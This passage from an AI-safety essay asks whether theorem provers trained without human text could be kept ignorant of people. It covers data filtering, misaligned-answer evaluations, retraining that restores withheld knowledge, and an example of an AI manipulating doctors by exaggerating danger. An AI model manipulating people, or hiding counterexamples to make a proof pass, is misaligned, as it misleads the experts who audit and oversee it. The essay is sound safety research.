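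The second finding matters for safety because it suggests that the text most useful to a prover isn't the text with the most information about people. But the experiment doesn't settle what a prover trained from scratch would lose. The pretrained versions got extra computation as well as extra text. All the versions also learned by imitating a fixed set of human proofs, which limited how much a model could learn without pretraining. With enough new theorems from self-play, the advantage of pretraining might shrink, or it might grow if a pretrained prover generates better theorems.

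*NaturalProofs* (2021) reports a starker result, that training from scratch failed where a pretrained model succeeded. This is weak evidence about formal proof, because the task was to find relevant references for theorems written in ordinary mathematical English, and a model that had to learn English from the training set was bound to do badly.

A fair test would give two networks of the same size the same total amount of computation, C. One would spend part of it on human text and the rest on self-play, and the other would spend all of it on self-play. Both would have the same formal statements, the same tools and the same test problems. The loss from leaving out human text would then be

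L(C) = (score with pretraining) − (score without it)

Researchers would need to repeat this with several values of C, because a head start that matters a lot in a small experiment might disappear in a large one. They would also need test problems from verified software or control systems, not only from competitions.

None of the experiments described here does this. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small provers that rely on search can compete with large general models at equal compute, and even their own small prover learned from human text. The evidence suggests that L(C) is positive at the scales researchers have tried, but nobody has measured its size. We therefore don't know whether a prover trained from scratch would need twice as much computation as a pretrained one to prove a useful safety theorem, or a million times as much.

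## Why world-modelling assistants need knowledge of people

The effect of training without human text is easier to judge for world-modelling assistants than for provers, because the assistants couldn't do their job at all without such text. A hospital's safety knowledge, for example, is spread over guidelines, spreadsheets, habits and arguments between doctors, and almost none of it is formal.

### From conversation to mathematics

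ARIA's April 2025 call named this work objective TA2(a), "World-modelling ML". Dalrymple wanted the assistants to translate between human language and formal language. They would also extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and images of charts, suggest corrections to inconsistent data, and find mathematical models in scientific papers. He expected them to discuss each component of a model with experts, much as programmers review one another's code.

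These tasks require a lot of ordinary knowledge about people. If a column of adult patients' weights contains 70, 82 and 154, an assistant should suspect that somebody entered the last figure in pounds instead of kilograms. A system that has learned only from axioms would have no reason to suspect this, because it wouldn't know what adults usually weigh.

The case studies in *UPPAAi* (2026), in which people built formal models with Claude, give some idea of what pretraining adds. In one session, Claude recognised a model as Fischer's protocol, a well-known method for keeping two processes from using the same resource at once. It explained the protocol to a learner in everyday terms and offered four experiments to try. In another, a user needed only 12 prompts to get a complete model of a pond under random rainfall, with a controller for its outlet. The sessions were not a controlled trial,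 but an assistant could hardly recognise a protocol it had never read about.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Somebody has to decide what counts as harm in a safety specification. Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 come to harm if the AI does nothing. With the AI running, 15 come to harm, of whom 12 are among the original 20 and three are not. Dalrymple's specification counts only those three, a rate of 0.3%. Counting everyone harmed would give a rate of 1.5%, down from 2% without the AI. A controller that did nothing would score zero on Dalrymple's measure, the best possible result, even though 20 people came to harm. This is one reason he also requires controllers to perform their task well.

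"Did nothing" is ambiguous too. It could mean that a nurse adjusts the drip by hand, or that nobody does. If nobody does, more patients would be harmed without the AI, so fewer of the injuries that occur with it running would count against it. Choosing between these definitions takes moral judgement and some knowledge of how a ward works. Ammann wants tools that help people express these goals and requirements, including when the knowledge is tacit or spread across several groups.

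Lawyers have a similar problem with words like "unfair". *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) examines ten provisions of EU law, from data protection to public procurement. A language model has to interpret a provision to turn it into formal rules, so the study compares versions by the decisions they lead to. The same method could work for harm. Two assistants could each write a definition, and a prover could search for a case that is harm under one definition but not the other. The search is purely formal, but people would have to decide whether the case is in fact harm.

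### A knowledgeable assistant and an ignorant prover

A natural compromise gives the two jobs to different systems. An assistant that knows about people, but is no more capable than a human expert, helps people write the world model and specification. A much stronger prover then receives only the symbols. This adds a difference in knowledge to ARIA's design, which already separated the systems by ability.

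The strongest system would then lack the knowledge of people needed to manipulate them, and the system that talks to people would be no more intelligent than they are. This is safer than giving one system both that knowledge and superhuman intelligence, but a human-level assistant could still mislead a tired or trusting expert, or make an honest mistake.

### A proof about one patient

Let x be the distance between a patient's blood sugar and its target, in units chosen so that danger begins at 1 in either direction. Every hour, a pump removes a fifth of the deviation. Exercise, stress and other disturbances, which we call w, then add or subtract up to 0.1:

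next x = 0.8x + w, where −0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1

The patient starts with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and the specification requires x to stay between −1 and 1. The assistant could give the prover this statement in Lean:

```
theorem t (x w : ℕ → ℝ)
    (h1 : |x 0| ≤ 0.5)
    (h2 : ∀ n, |w n| ≤ 0.1)
    (h3 : ∀ n, x (n + 1) = 0.8 * x n + w n) :
    ∀ n, |x n| ≤ 1
```

The first line introduces x and w as endless lists of real numbers, with one entry for each hour. The next three lines give the starting range, the limit on the disturbance and the rule for the next hour, and the last line is the claim. The statement doesn't mention a patient, a pump or sugar.

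The prover has to find a range of values that x can never leave. The range from −0.5 to 0.5 works, for three reasons:

1. It contains every possible starting value.
2. Every value in it is safe, because 0.5 is less than 1.
3. If x is in the range, so is the next x. The largest possible next value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, and by the same calculation the smallest is −0.5.

By induction, x stays in the range forever. The range is a simple barrier certificate, a boundary that the system can't cross to get from a safe start to an unsafe state. The checker only has to confirm a little arithmetic.

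Now suppose that the assistant took the figure of 0.1 from the records of patients who were fasting before surgery. In patients who eat, the disturbance can reach 0.3. If a patient starts at 0.5 and the disturbance is 0.3 every hour, x rises like this:

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.988 | 1.09 |

The patient is in danger by the fourth hour. In the long run x approaches the value b at which the pump and the disturbance balance:

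b = 0.8b + 0.3, so b = 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5

The proof is still valid, because the theorem covers only disturbances of up to 0.1. A frontier model given the same statement could have found the same proof. The prover's ignorance did not cause the error and could not correct it. The risk comes from the assistant that chose the number and the people who audit it.

An ignorant prover can make the audit easier, though. People could ask it for the largest disturbance at which the patient stays safe, which is 0.2, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1. Doctors then only have to decide whether anything could push a patient's blood sugar by more than 0.2 in an hour, rather than whether 0.1 is exactly right. A doctor who considers the effect of a meal will say yes.

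Monitoring the patient would also help. If x goes from 0.5 to 0.7 in the first hour, the disturbance must have been 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3, three times the assumed limit. A monitor could raise the alarm three hours before x passes 1, leaving time to call a nurse or switch to the kind of backup controller Dalrymple proposes. But monitoring won't reveal a mistake in the specification. If the patient is a child for whom danger begins at 0.4, every reading could fit the world model while the child comes to harm.

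### How often assistants make mistakes

The patient's world model has one rule and a few numbers. For larger world models, current assistants are much better at writing a model that runs than one that is correct.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could write world models of nine simple games. Of the 135 world models they wrote, 134 were internally consistent and could run, but only 28 matched the researchers' own versions. The main fault was added structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the description ruled out, and its world model grew to 101 states.

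A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since two good models can describe a game at different levels of detail. But an invented bid changes which strategies exist, and no planner or prover can correct that. For less precisely described situations, such as sharing out scarce resources, four of the five language models tended to leave out expected things rather than invent extra ones.

An assistant's knowledge of people can introduce errors. Djaffal and colleagues also changed only the country named in a description. For one scenario, Llama 3.3 wrote a world model with 8 states under the label "India" and one with 16 states under a label for Native Americans in the United States. The researchers had only one sample for each label, so the difference could be chance, and they do not yet call it bias. Dalrymple had earlier wanted to avoid applications where language models might introduce systemic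 bias, unless the team had a plan to deal with it. He also warned that the numbers in even a fully transparent model can contain hidden bias.

Specifications for ordinary computer programs are easier to study because researchers can test them against known answers. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 3,037 programming exercises into Lean specifications. Each specification had two versions, one that described a correct answer and one that a computer could run on test cases. Experts reviewed 300 of the exercises and found errors in 21, and attempts to prove the sample programs correct revealed one more. All 22 had already passed the tests and the AI judges.

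An error rate of 22 in 300 is about 7%. If a hospital's world model needed 50 definitions, each with an independent 7% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 2 or 3%. Real definitions of harm are probably harder to write than programming exercises, so human review would be hard to avoid.

Provers can do part of the reviewing. Attempts to prove that the two versions agreed exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 exercises. But in nine of the 300 exercises that experts reviewed, both versions contained the same misunderstanding. Two assistants' definitions of harm could also agree and be wrong in the same way, especially if both had learned from the same text.

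*AuXSpec* also offers some support for using a weaker assistant. The researchers trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write specifications. After training, it produced an acceptable specification within four tries for 84.3% of the test exercises, up from 14.3%, and it did better than every frontier model they tested. An assistant for a narrow kind of specification may not need to be a frontier model, though this one began with general pretraining.

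Another risk is that an assistant will describe what a system does instead of what it should do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 903 faulty C programs, with descriptions of what they were supposed to do. Each model wrote a valid specification that matched the description for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, a verifier accepted the faulty program. In 111 of those cases the specification matched the faulty behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the fault.

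The results might be better with current methods, because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. Many of GPT-5.5's specifications were also too complicated to classify, and some of those may have been correct. Still, an assistant that learns from a hospital's records could make the same kind of mistake. If patients on a ward often wait four hours for a drug they need within an hour, the assistant might record a four-hour wait as normal and write a specification that allows it.

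A stronger prover could give assistants less reason to choose definitions because they are easy to prove. The same study includes a program that counts the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the specification, and the verifier proved it immediately. When it also saw the description, it defined the pattern step by step, as the description did, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. The second specification was closer to what people had asked for, but proving it required induction.

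Unfamiliar formal languages make an assistant's work harder. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on TLA+, a language that Amazon and Microsoft use for distributed computer systems. With the best of four prompting methods, only 8.6% of attempts produced a specification that passed automated checking. This is weak evidence about frontier models. The researchers attribute the low rate to a lack of public TLA+ examples, of which only a few hundred exist. ARIA set out to create a new modelling language, which would have no examples at first.

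### What a world model tells the prover about people

The compromise relies on the prover staying ignorant of people, but a world model can reveal more about them than the daily rhythm of a power grid. The table gives some invented examples.

| World model | Facts about people it might contain | What remains after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | How patients react to drugs, and how nurses react to alarms | A signal that gets slower replies the more often the controller sends it |
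| Power grid | When people get up, cook and go to bed | A demand that rises and falls every 24 steps |
| Epidemic | How often people meet, and how many obey a lockdown | A quantity that spreads by contact, and a switch that slows it |

Joining models also gives the prover more to learn from. Dalrymple wanted an epidemic model to connect to a power grid model, because a lockdown changes when people use electricity.

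Renaming the variables does little to hide the subject from a pretrained prover. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 planning problems of eight kinds, then replaced every name with a random string. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised four of the eight kinds from their structure alone, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. A frontier model would probably recognise the standard equations for an epidemic just as easily.

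Renaming also reduced the number of problems the models solved, from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5. It didn't affect conventional planning programs, which attach no meaning to names. A prover trained from scratch on random names should be closer to the conventional programs, because "patient" is already a meaningless string to it and renaming hides very little more. But if developers choose new names for each theorem, the prover will find it harder to connect facts about the same thing from different theorems. Developers should use random strings rather than misleading real words, which confused language models more in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026).

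A prover's input may contain a 24-step cycle that reflects people's daily routines, such as eating breakfast, without any indication that the cycle concerns people. This kind of fact seems fairly harmless as long as the people in the model don't respond to the system's messages.

Ignorance of people gives much less protection when people respond to a system's output. Suppose a system advises doctors and can word its advice in two ways. Its world model predicts that doctors will follow version A 60% of the time and version B 90% of the time. An AI that designs a strategy to get the advice followed will choose B. It can manipulate doctors this way without knowing that B works by exaggerating the danger to the patient, because it only needs the two percentages. Only someone who understands what B means can add a rule against the exaggeration.

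Modellers could instead leave out how doctors respond and require the system to be safe whatever the doctors do. The AI would then learn nothing about influencing doctors, but the theorem would be harder to prove and might be false.

The patient example involves a similar trade-off, since hiding information about people from the prover makes the proof depend more on the assistant's summary of them. The Lean statement reveals almost nothing about people because the assistant reduced everything it knew about meals, stress and exercise to the number 0.1, and that number was wrong. A more detailed model could calculate the disturbance from mealtimes and portion sizes, which a nurse could easily check, but then the prover would see when patients eat.

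### Explaining counterexamples

When a proof fails, the prover or checker may return a counterexample, a specific case that breaks the specification. If the disturbance can reach 0.3, one counterexample is a starting value of 0.5 followed by four disturbances of 0.3. A doctor would want to hear that this means a patient who starts near the upper limit and keeps eating could be in danger within four hours, but a prover trained without internet data can't explain that.

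*ModelWisdom* (2026) reports that even people who use formal models in their work have trouble interpreting raw counterexamples, and it presents a tool that uses language models to explain them. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a proposal by Moreira and Campos for a chatbot that would explain counterexamples to designers and other experts with no training in formal methods.

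Counterexamples are useful to the assistant too. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered 65 questions about what a haemodialysis machine must do in particular situations. When it got one wrong, a formal tool gave it feedback so it could try again. The success rate of these repairs was 18.5 percentage points higher when the feedback included a specific counterexample than when it only named the requirements that the answer violated. The prover can therefore work without English, as long as the assistant can interpret its output.

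Some information is lost in the process. A program can restore the original names from a list, but it is harder to explain a quantity that the prover invented during its search, such as a combination of twelve variables that no doctor has a word for. People don't need to understand such a quantity in an accepted proof, but they might need to if it is the best clue to why a proof failed. A single system that understood both the mathematics and the ward could explain it better than a weaker assistant working from the prover's symbols.

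An ignorant prover will also return absurd counterexamples. If nobody stated that body weight is positive, it might report that the pump fails for a patient who weighs −3 kilograms. The assistant can add the missing assumption and try again. But it could also dismiss a real danger as unrealistic, perhaps by assuming that patients never eat at night. The theorem would then become provable, and the experts might never see the counterexample. Auditors should therefore see the counterexamples that the assistant rejected and every assumption it added to rule them out.

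## Removing only some knowledge from the training data

Developers could train a prover on less than the whole internet but more than axioms alone. They could remove chosen subjects from the pretraining data (data filtering), pretrain only on mathematics and code, or start with synthetic formal data and add ordinary text later. Any of these might preserve some of the skill that provers get from human text. But the safety proposal requires a prover with no usable model of people, and researchers have mostly tried to withhold much narrower kinds of knowledge.

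### Filtering out hazardous biology

The most thoroughly tested filters remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but some trained on filtered text.

A language model first picked out terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the dangerous topics. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept nearly half of them. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained for equally long. Filtering took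 less than 1% as much computation as training.

When the models had to judge possible answers one at a time, the filtered ones did no better than chance on questions about the withheld biology. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge.

A team at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related science fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

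(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly, although the results for mathematics were noisier.

Some companies already filter their data this way. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes documentation in which OpenAI mentions filtering an open-weight model's training data, in particular to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about their pretraining.

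All these models would be less useful to a bioterrorist, but they read nearly as much about people as the unfiltered ones did.

### Filtering out text about AI

Another kind of filter might limit situational awareness. *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes removing documents about how models work internally and how researchers detect misaligned AI. Its author expects this to make models much safer with almost no loss of general ability. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work towards a similar experiment, which would remove discussions of how researchers evaluate and control AI.

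The closest published experiment is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes O'Brien. It again used models with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered out most discussion of AI. The blocklist flagged any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. One of the listed terms is "transformer", the network design behind most language models, so the filter probably also removed some articles about electrical transformers, which a prover for power grids might need.

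The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. On questions based on articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability and the unfiltered model 49%.

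A prover that couldn't read English would be guessing, so it would choose the misaligned action about 50% of the time. It would therefore score slightly worse than the unfiltered model, even though it would be far less able to manipulate anyone. The test also can't show whether a model would work out for itself that it was an AI, because the prompt includes this fact and the filter was designed to keep some basic knowledge about AI.

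Tice and colleagues got a much bigger improvement by adding text than by removing it. When they added millions of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well (about 1% of the total) to the unfiltered data, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 9%. One commenter in the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of this effect came from the documents' similarity to the test questions. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

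This remedy conflicts with the aim of keeping a prover ignorant, because the added documents describe AI systems in high-stakes situations and explain the systems' behavior. A model that reads them learns more about its own position. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still matter for some subjects, such as how researchers monitor a model's reasoning.

### Why people are harder to filter out

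None of these experiments filtered out knowledge of people or measured situational awareness. A search found no studies that did either, although it may have missed some.

A hypothesis from O'Brien and colleagues suggests that filtering out knowledge about people would work poorly. They noticed that in other researchers' experiments, filtering out toxic text had not reliably made models safer and had sometimes made them easier to trick. They suspect that filters work well on precise facts that appear in only a few documents, such as a laboratory technique, but do much less to prevent tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on any particular fact.

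Facts about people are spread across almost everything people write. A recipe shows what people like to eat, and a complaint about a late train shows what annoys them. If developers removed books on psychology, advertising and fraud, the model would lack some of the theory, but it could still learn how flattery works from novels.

A small error rate also matters more when the subject makes up more of the data. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the documents on a subject from a collection of 500 billion tokens. If the subject is dangerous biology and makes up 1% of the collection, 50 million tokens remain. If the subject is people and half the collection reveals something about them, 2.5 billion tokens remain, which would take a person more than 40 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day.

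Developers may find it hard even to tell which filter is best. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents written by a language model. The most accurate was a large model given written instructions about what counted as harmful. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions. They suggest this is because real documents differ from the synthetic ones and because harm is hard to define in a prompt. It would be even harder to define which documents reveal something about people.

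Finer filters could waste less text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents works even when the labels are imperfect. A token-level filter could keep a proof in a textbook and delete the anecdote about the mathematician who found it.

A rule that excludes text by date is much clearer than one that excludes it by subject, but experiments with historical text show that excluded facts can still get through. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. The researchers had to remove modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes from scanned books, and they don't claim to have found everything. They also report that an earlier model built by others, trained on London texts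 from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Another, with a cutoff of 1930, could identify who was president of the United States in 1936.

TypewriterLM also shows how much a model can learn about people from text that contains nothing about AI. Its training text includes novels, parliamentary debates and the records of a criminal court. A model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier could learn a great deal about lying from such sources without learning what a language model is.

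### Training only on mathematics and code

If most ordinary text reveals something about people, developers could start with no data and add only mathematics and code, much as Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for their agent. This might keep much of the benefit of pretraining, since Polu and Sutskever found that mathematical text helped their prover more than general web text.

*building a cognitive core 1*, a post on a personal blog, describes a small project with a related aim, which was to build a very small model that reasons well but stores few facts. Its author pretrained models with 0.8 billion parameters on a collection of mathematical text, then tried adding three kinds of synthetic data. The models trained with synthetic data scored higher on two mathematics tests and reached the original model's final performance after much less training.

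The project compares different mathematical datasets, so it doesn't measure what a model loses without general text. It doesn't measure knowledge of people either, but one of its tests, GSM8K, consists of school word problems, many of them about people shopping, cooking or earning money. A high score on GSM8K therefore suggests that a model has learned something about everyday life.

Mathematical text can teach a model even more than this. Here is an invented example:

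*A shop sells 40 umbrellas a day at £10 each. When it cuts the price to £9.99, it sells 55. How much more does it earn each day?*

A model needs only arithmetic to find the answer, £149.45, but the problem also suggests that people are easily tempted by prices just below a round number. A million such problems could contain a lot of applied psychology.

Code can also reveal information about people. For example, an online shop's program might try two versions of a message on its customers and keep the one that gets more clicks. The next table lists some sources of information about people and how developers could remove them.

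| Material | What it could reveal | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | What people buy, and how prices affect them | Keep only the equations |
| Comments in code | How programmers joke, argue and ask for help | Delete them |
| Messages to users | What persuades people to click or pay | Replace them with numbers |
| Names of variables and functions | What a program's users do | Replace them with random strings |
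| Economics and game theory | How people bargain, and what mistakes they make | Leave out these subjects |

Rewriting documents would preserve more information than deleting them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that rephrases harmful documents and explains the harm, so that models can still learn the historical or scientific facts in them. A language model could similarly rewrite the umbrella problem as 55 × 9.99 − 40 × 10.

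Developers would then have to make sure that the rewritten version contained only mathematics. Luo and colleagues solved a similar problem when they taught TypewriterLM to answer questions. They used a program to reject any answer containing a word that did not appear in the historical source, unless the word was on a short list of common words such as "the". This kind of check would be easier for formal mathematics, because a formal language can have a small, fixed vocabulary.

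After this cleaning, the training data would look a lot like the formal material that a prover trained from scratch may use. The prover would lose the informal explanations that help with planning, but it could still learn from the structure of millions of real programs. Learning from real programs might be especially valuable for proofs about software, although nobody seems to have measured the benefit.

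Restricting the training data also leaves less of it. TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model a little over half its size, answered 77.4%. Qwen3-4B was trained on far more text, but that isn't necessarily the only reason for the gap, because some of the questions may involve ideas from after 1913. Still, developers who exclude most of the web will have to train on less data or generate their own.

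### Starting with formal data

Researchers have also tried training networks on synthetic formal data, generated by simple rules, before ordinary text. One rule produces strings of correctly nested brackets, where the network has to remember which brackets are still open to predict which one can close next. This teaches it to keep track of structure without teaching it facts about the world.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting with this kind of formal data improved models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, even when it made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the total data. One model that started this way needed 45% fewer tokens of English web text to reach the same accuracy in predicting text, and another needed 33% fewer tokens of code. *Logic Before Language* (2026) also uses formal derivations to prepare a model for learning language in general,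 rather than to train it in logic.

The method withholds almost no knowledge, because the model still trains on ordinary text after the formal data. A model that would have trained on 100 billion tokens of web text might instead train on 55 billion, which is easily enough to learn about people. The formal data affects how efficiently the model learns, but most of what it learns about the world still comes from the web text.

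The saving on code suggests that a stricter design could work, in which a prover starts with formal data, moves on to code without names or comments, and never reads English. Jiang and colleagues see their work as a step towards separating reasoning from knowledge. But they haven't shown that a model can do without ordinary text, since all their gains appear after it has read some.

### How withheld knowledge comes back

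A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing facts if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer.

A prover's prompt is a theorem, perhaps with a long world model attached, and the prover can use any facts about people in that world model, such as the doctors' response rates in the earlier example. The developers control what goes into the prompt, though, whereas the makers of an open-weight model can't stop a user from adding a web search.

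Further training can also restore what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology knowledge in their filtered models with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. This was far less effective than it was on models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could go further. No defence they tested withstood a combination of further training and helpful prompts.

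O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker would be finding good data. The biology documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Data that teaches a model about people is much easier to get, because anyone can download a novel or an online argument for free. As a control, they also trained their filtered models on Wikipedia articles, and this did not bring back the dangerous biology knowledge. The same articles would, however, teach a prover a lot about people.

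A thief could do this deliberately, but the developers might also do it by accident. Most language models go through instruction tuning, which trains them on examples of requests and good answers. Luo and colleagues warn that ordinary instruction tuning would bring modern language and ideas back into a historical model, even if the examples mentioned no modern facts. For a prover, the obvious precaution is to skip this stage and train it only on the checker's feedback.

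*DETER* (2026) presents a method meant to make withheld knowledge harder to restore. It occasionally uses the unwanted documents during pretraining to push the model away from learning the subject, rather than discarding them. The method is poorly suited to a prover that should know nothing about people, because developers would have to expose the prover to text about people to suppress what it learned about them.

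### Testing for ignorance of people

Developers would need a way to check whether a filter had worked. Multiple-choice tests can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set of hazardous biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Asking a model about itself is also an unreliable way to find out what it has learned about AI. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a version of the OLMo language model described a typical human day when asked for its own diary. When asked to write as a fictional AI, the same model produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 entries, so it could describe an AI's day even though the first request didn't show this.

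Luo and colleagues used a more direct measure, which is how much a piece of text surprises the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

If a model gives a 40-byte sentence a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, the model's surprise is 80 bits over 40 bytes, or 2 bits per byte. The historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoff dates than for earlier ones, while a modern model's surprise showed little difference.

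A similar test could compare "most people sleep at night" with "most people sleep at noon". A model that knew about people should assign the second sentence a lower probability. One pair proves little, since "sleep" and "night" often appear together, but thousands of varied pairs could show how much knowledge a filter had removed. A prover trained without any English would need a different test, such as predicting the next few hours of electricity demand from unlabelled numbers.

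Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train. Two models of that size, one pretrained on general text and the other only on cleaned mathematics and code, would therefore cost about $70,000. Researchers could compare the models' theorem-proving ability and their knowledge of people. The next table shows what the existing evidence covers.

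| Option | Knowledge withheld | Evidence of effect | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out hazardous biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | Facts from one area of biology | Answers at chance level on one kind of test, with strong resistance to retraining | None seen in unrelated subjects |
| Filtering out weapons science (Chen and colleagues) | Facts about four kinds of weapon | A third of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared | No significant drop |
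| Filtering out text about AI (Tice and colleagues) | Most discussion of AI | Misaligned answers fell from 45% to 31% | About one percentage point on average |
| Using only text from before 1914 (Luo and colleagues) | Later events and inventions | Later events surprised the model more | Well below modern models, partly for lack of data |
| Training only on mathematics and code | Most prose about people, but not word problems or comments | No measurement of knowledge of people | Not measured in a fair comparison |
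| Formal data followed by ordinary text (Jiang and colleagues) | Almost nothing | Not intended to withhold knowledge | None, since training became more efficient |
| Formal data only | Nearly everything about people | No direct measurement | Probably large, but unknown |

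## Why programmes fall back on pretrained frontier models

A hospital that buys a safety proof for its insulin pumps gets the same guarantee whichever AI found the proof. This is the main attraction of proof checking, but it also means the hospital has no reason to pay extra for a prover trained from scratch. If a frontier model finds the proof sooner, a buyer who wants only the guarantee will use that model.

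Regulators have much the same incentive. Ammann wants proofs to pass easily between organisations, so that a regulator could accept a company's safety case, or one team could build on a component that another had verified. The recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question, but doesn't need to know what the prover was trained on.

### The price of an ignorant prover

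An invented example shows what a weaker prover might cost. A project has 1,000 proof obligations, the separate statements that together establish that a system is safe. A pretrained prover settles 98% of them and a prover trained from scratch settles 80%. Human experts prove the rest, at two days each:

pretrained: 20 × 2 = 40 expert-days

trained from scratch: 200 × 2 = 400 expert-days

The experts have ten times as much work with the prover trained from scratch, because their work is proportional to the share of obligations the prover fails to settle. If this prover settles a share s of the obligations, the extra work is 2,000 × (0.98 − s) days, so each percentage point it gains saves 20 days.

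| Share settled by the prover trained from scratch | Expert-days | Extra days compared with the pretrained prover |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 360 |
| 90% | 200 | 160 |
| 95% | 100 | 60 |
| 97% | 60 | 20 |
| 98% | 40 | 0 |

If a prover trained without internet data reached 95%, a cautious buyer might accept the extra 60 expert-days. But pretrained provers are improving too. If the pretrained one reached 99.5% in the meantime, its buyer would need only 10 expert-days, and the cautious buyer would again need ten times as many.

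The calculation may exaggerate the difference, because the pretrained prover presumably leaves only the hardest obligations unproved. If those 20 take four days each, and the other 180 that the weaker prover fails to prove take one day each, the totals are 80 days with the pretrained prover and 260 with the weaker one.

A buyer could also try the ignorant prover first and pass its 200 failures to the pretrained frontier model. This brings the work back down to 40 days, but the frontier model writes 180 of the proofs, so the buyer still has to contain it.

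The developer of a frontier model can also spread the cost of pretraining over all the model's users, whereas only people who want proofs would pay for a specialised prover trained without internet data. If that prover cost £20 million to build and 50 projects split the bill equally, each would owe £400,000 before any expert had started work.

### Hubinger's two tests

Hubinger judged his 11 proposals on alignment and on two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train AI that way without losing the whole lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He considers both necessary because a safe proposal that nobody uses doesn't reduce the danger from the AI that people use instead.

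Hubinger thought the training competitiveness of STEM AI would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with problems in fields such as language. A prover trained from scratch has to compete with existing language models that can already prove theorems. Nobody has measured how much extra computation it would need to do so, so we don't know whether a leading company could afford it.

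The test is a little easier for a prover than for STEM AI, though. Hubinger had in mind a team's main route to advanced AI, where a slow method could make the team lose its lead. A company could train an ignorant prover as a side project, which would take money and staff, and still compete with its frontier models.

Whether a prover trained without internet data is performance-competitive depends on what the customer wants. A customer with a finished theorem statement needs only a proof, so the prover is competitive if it finds enough proofs at a reasonable price. But many customers will also want help with specifications, counterexamples and repairs, which the prover can't give without a second system.

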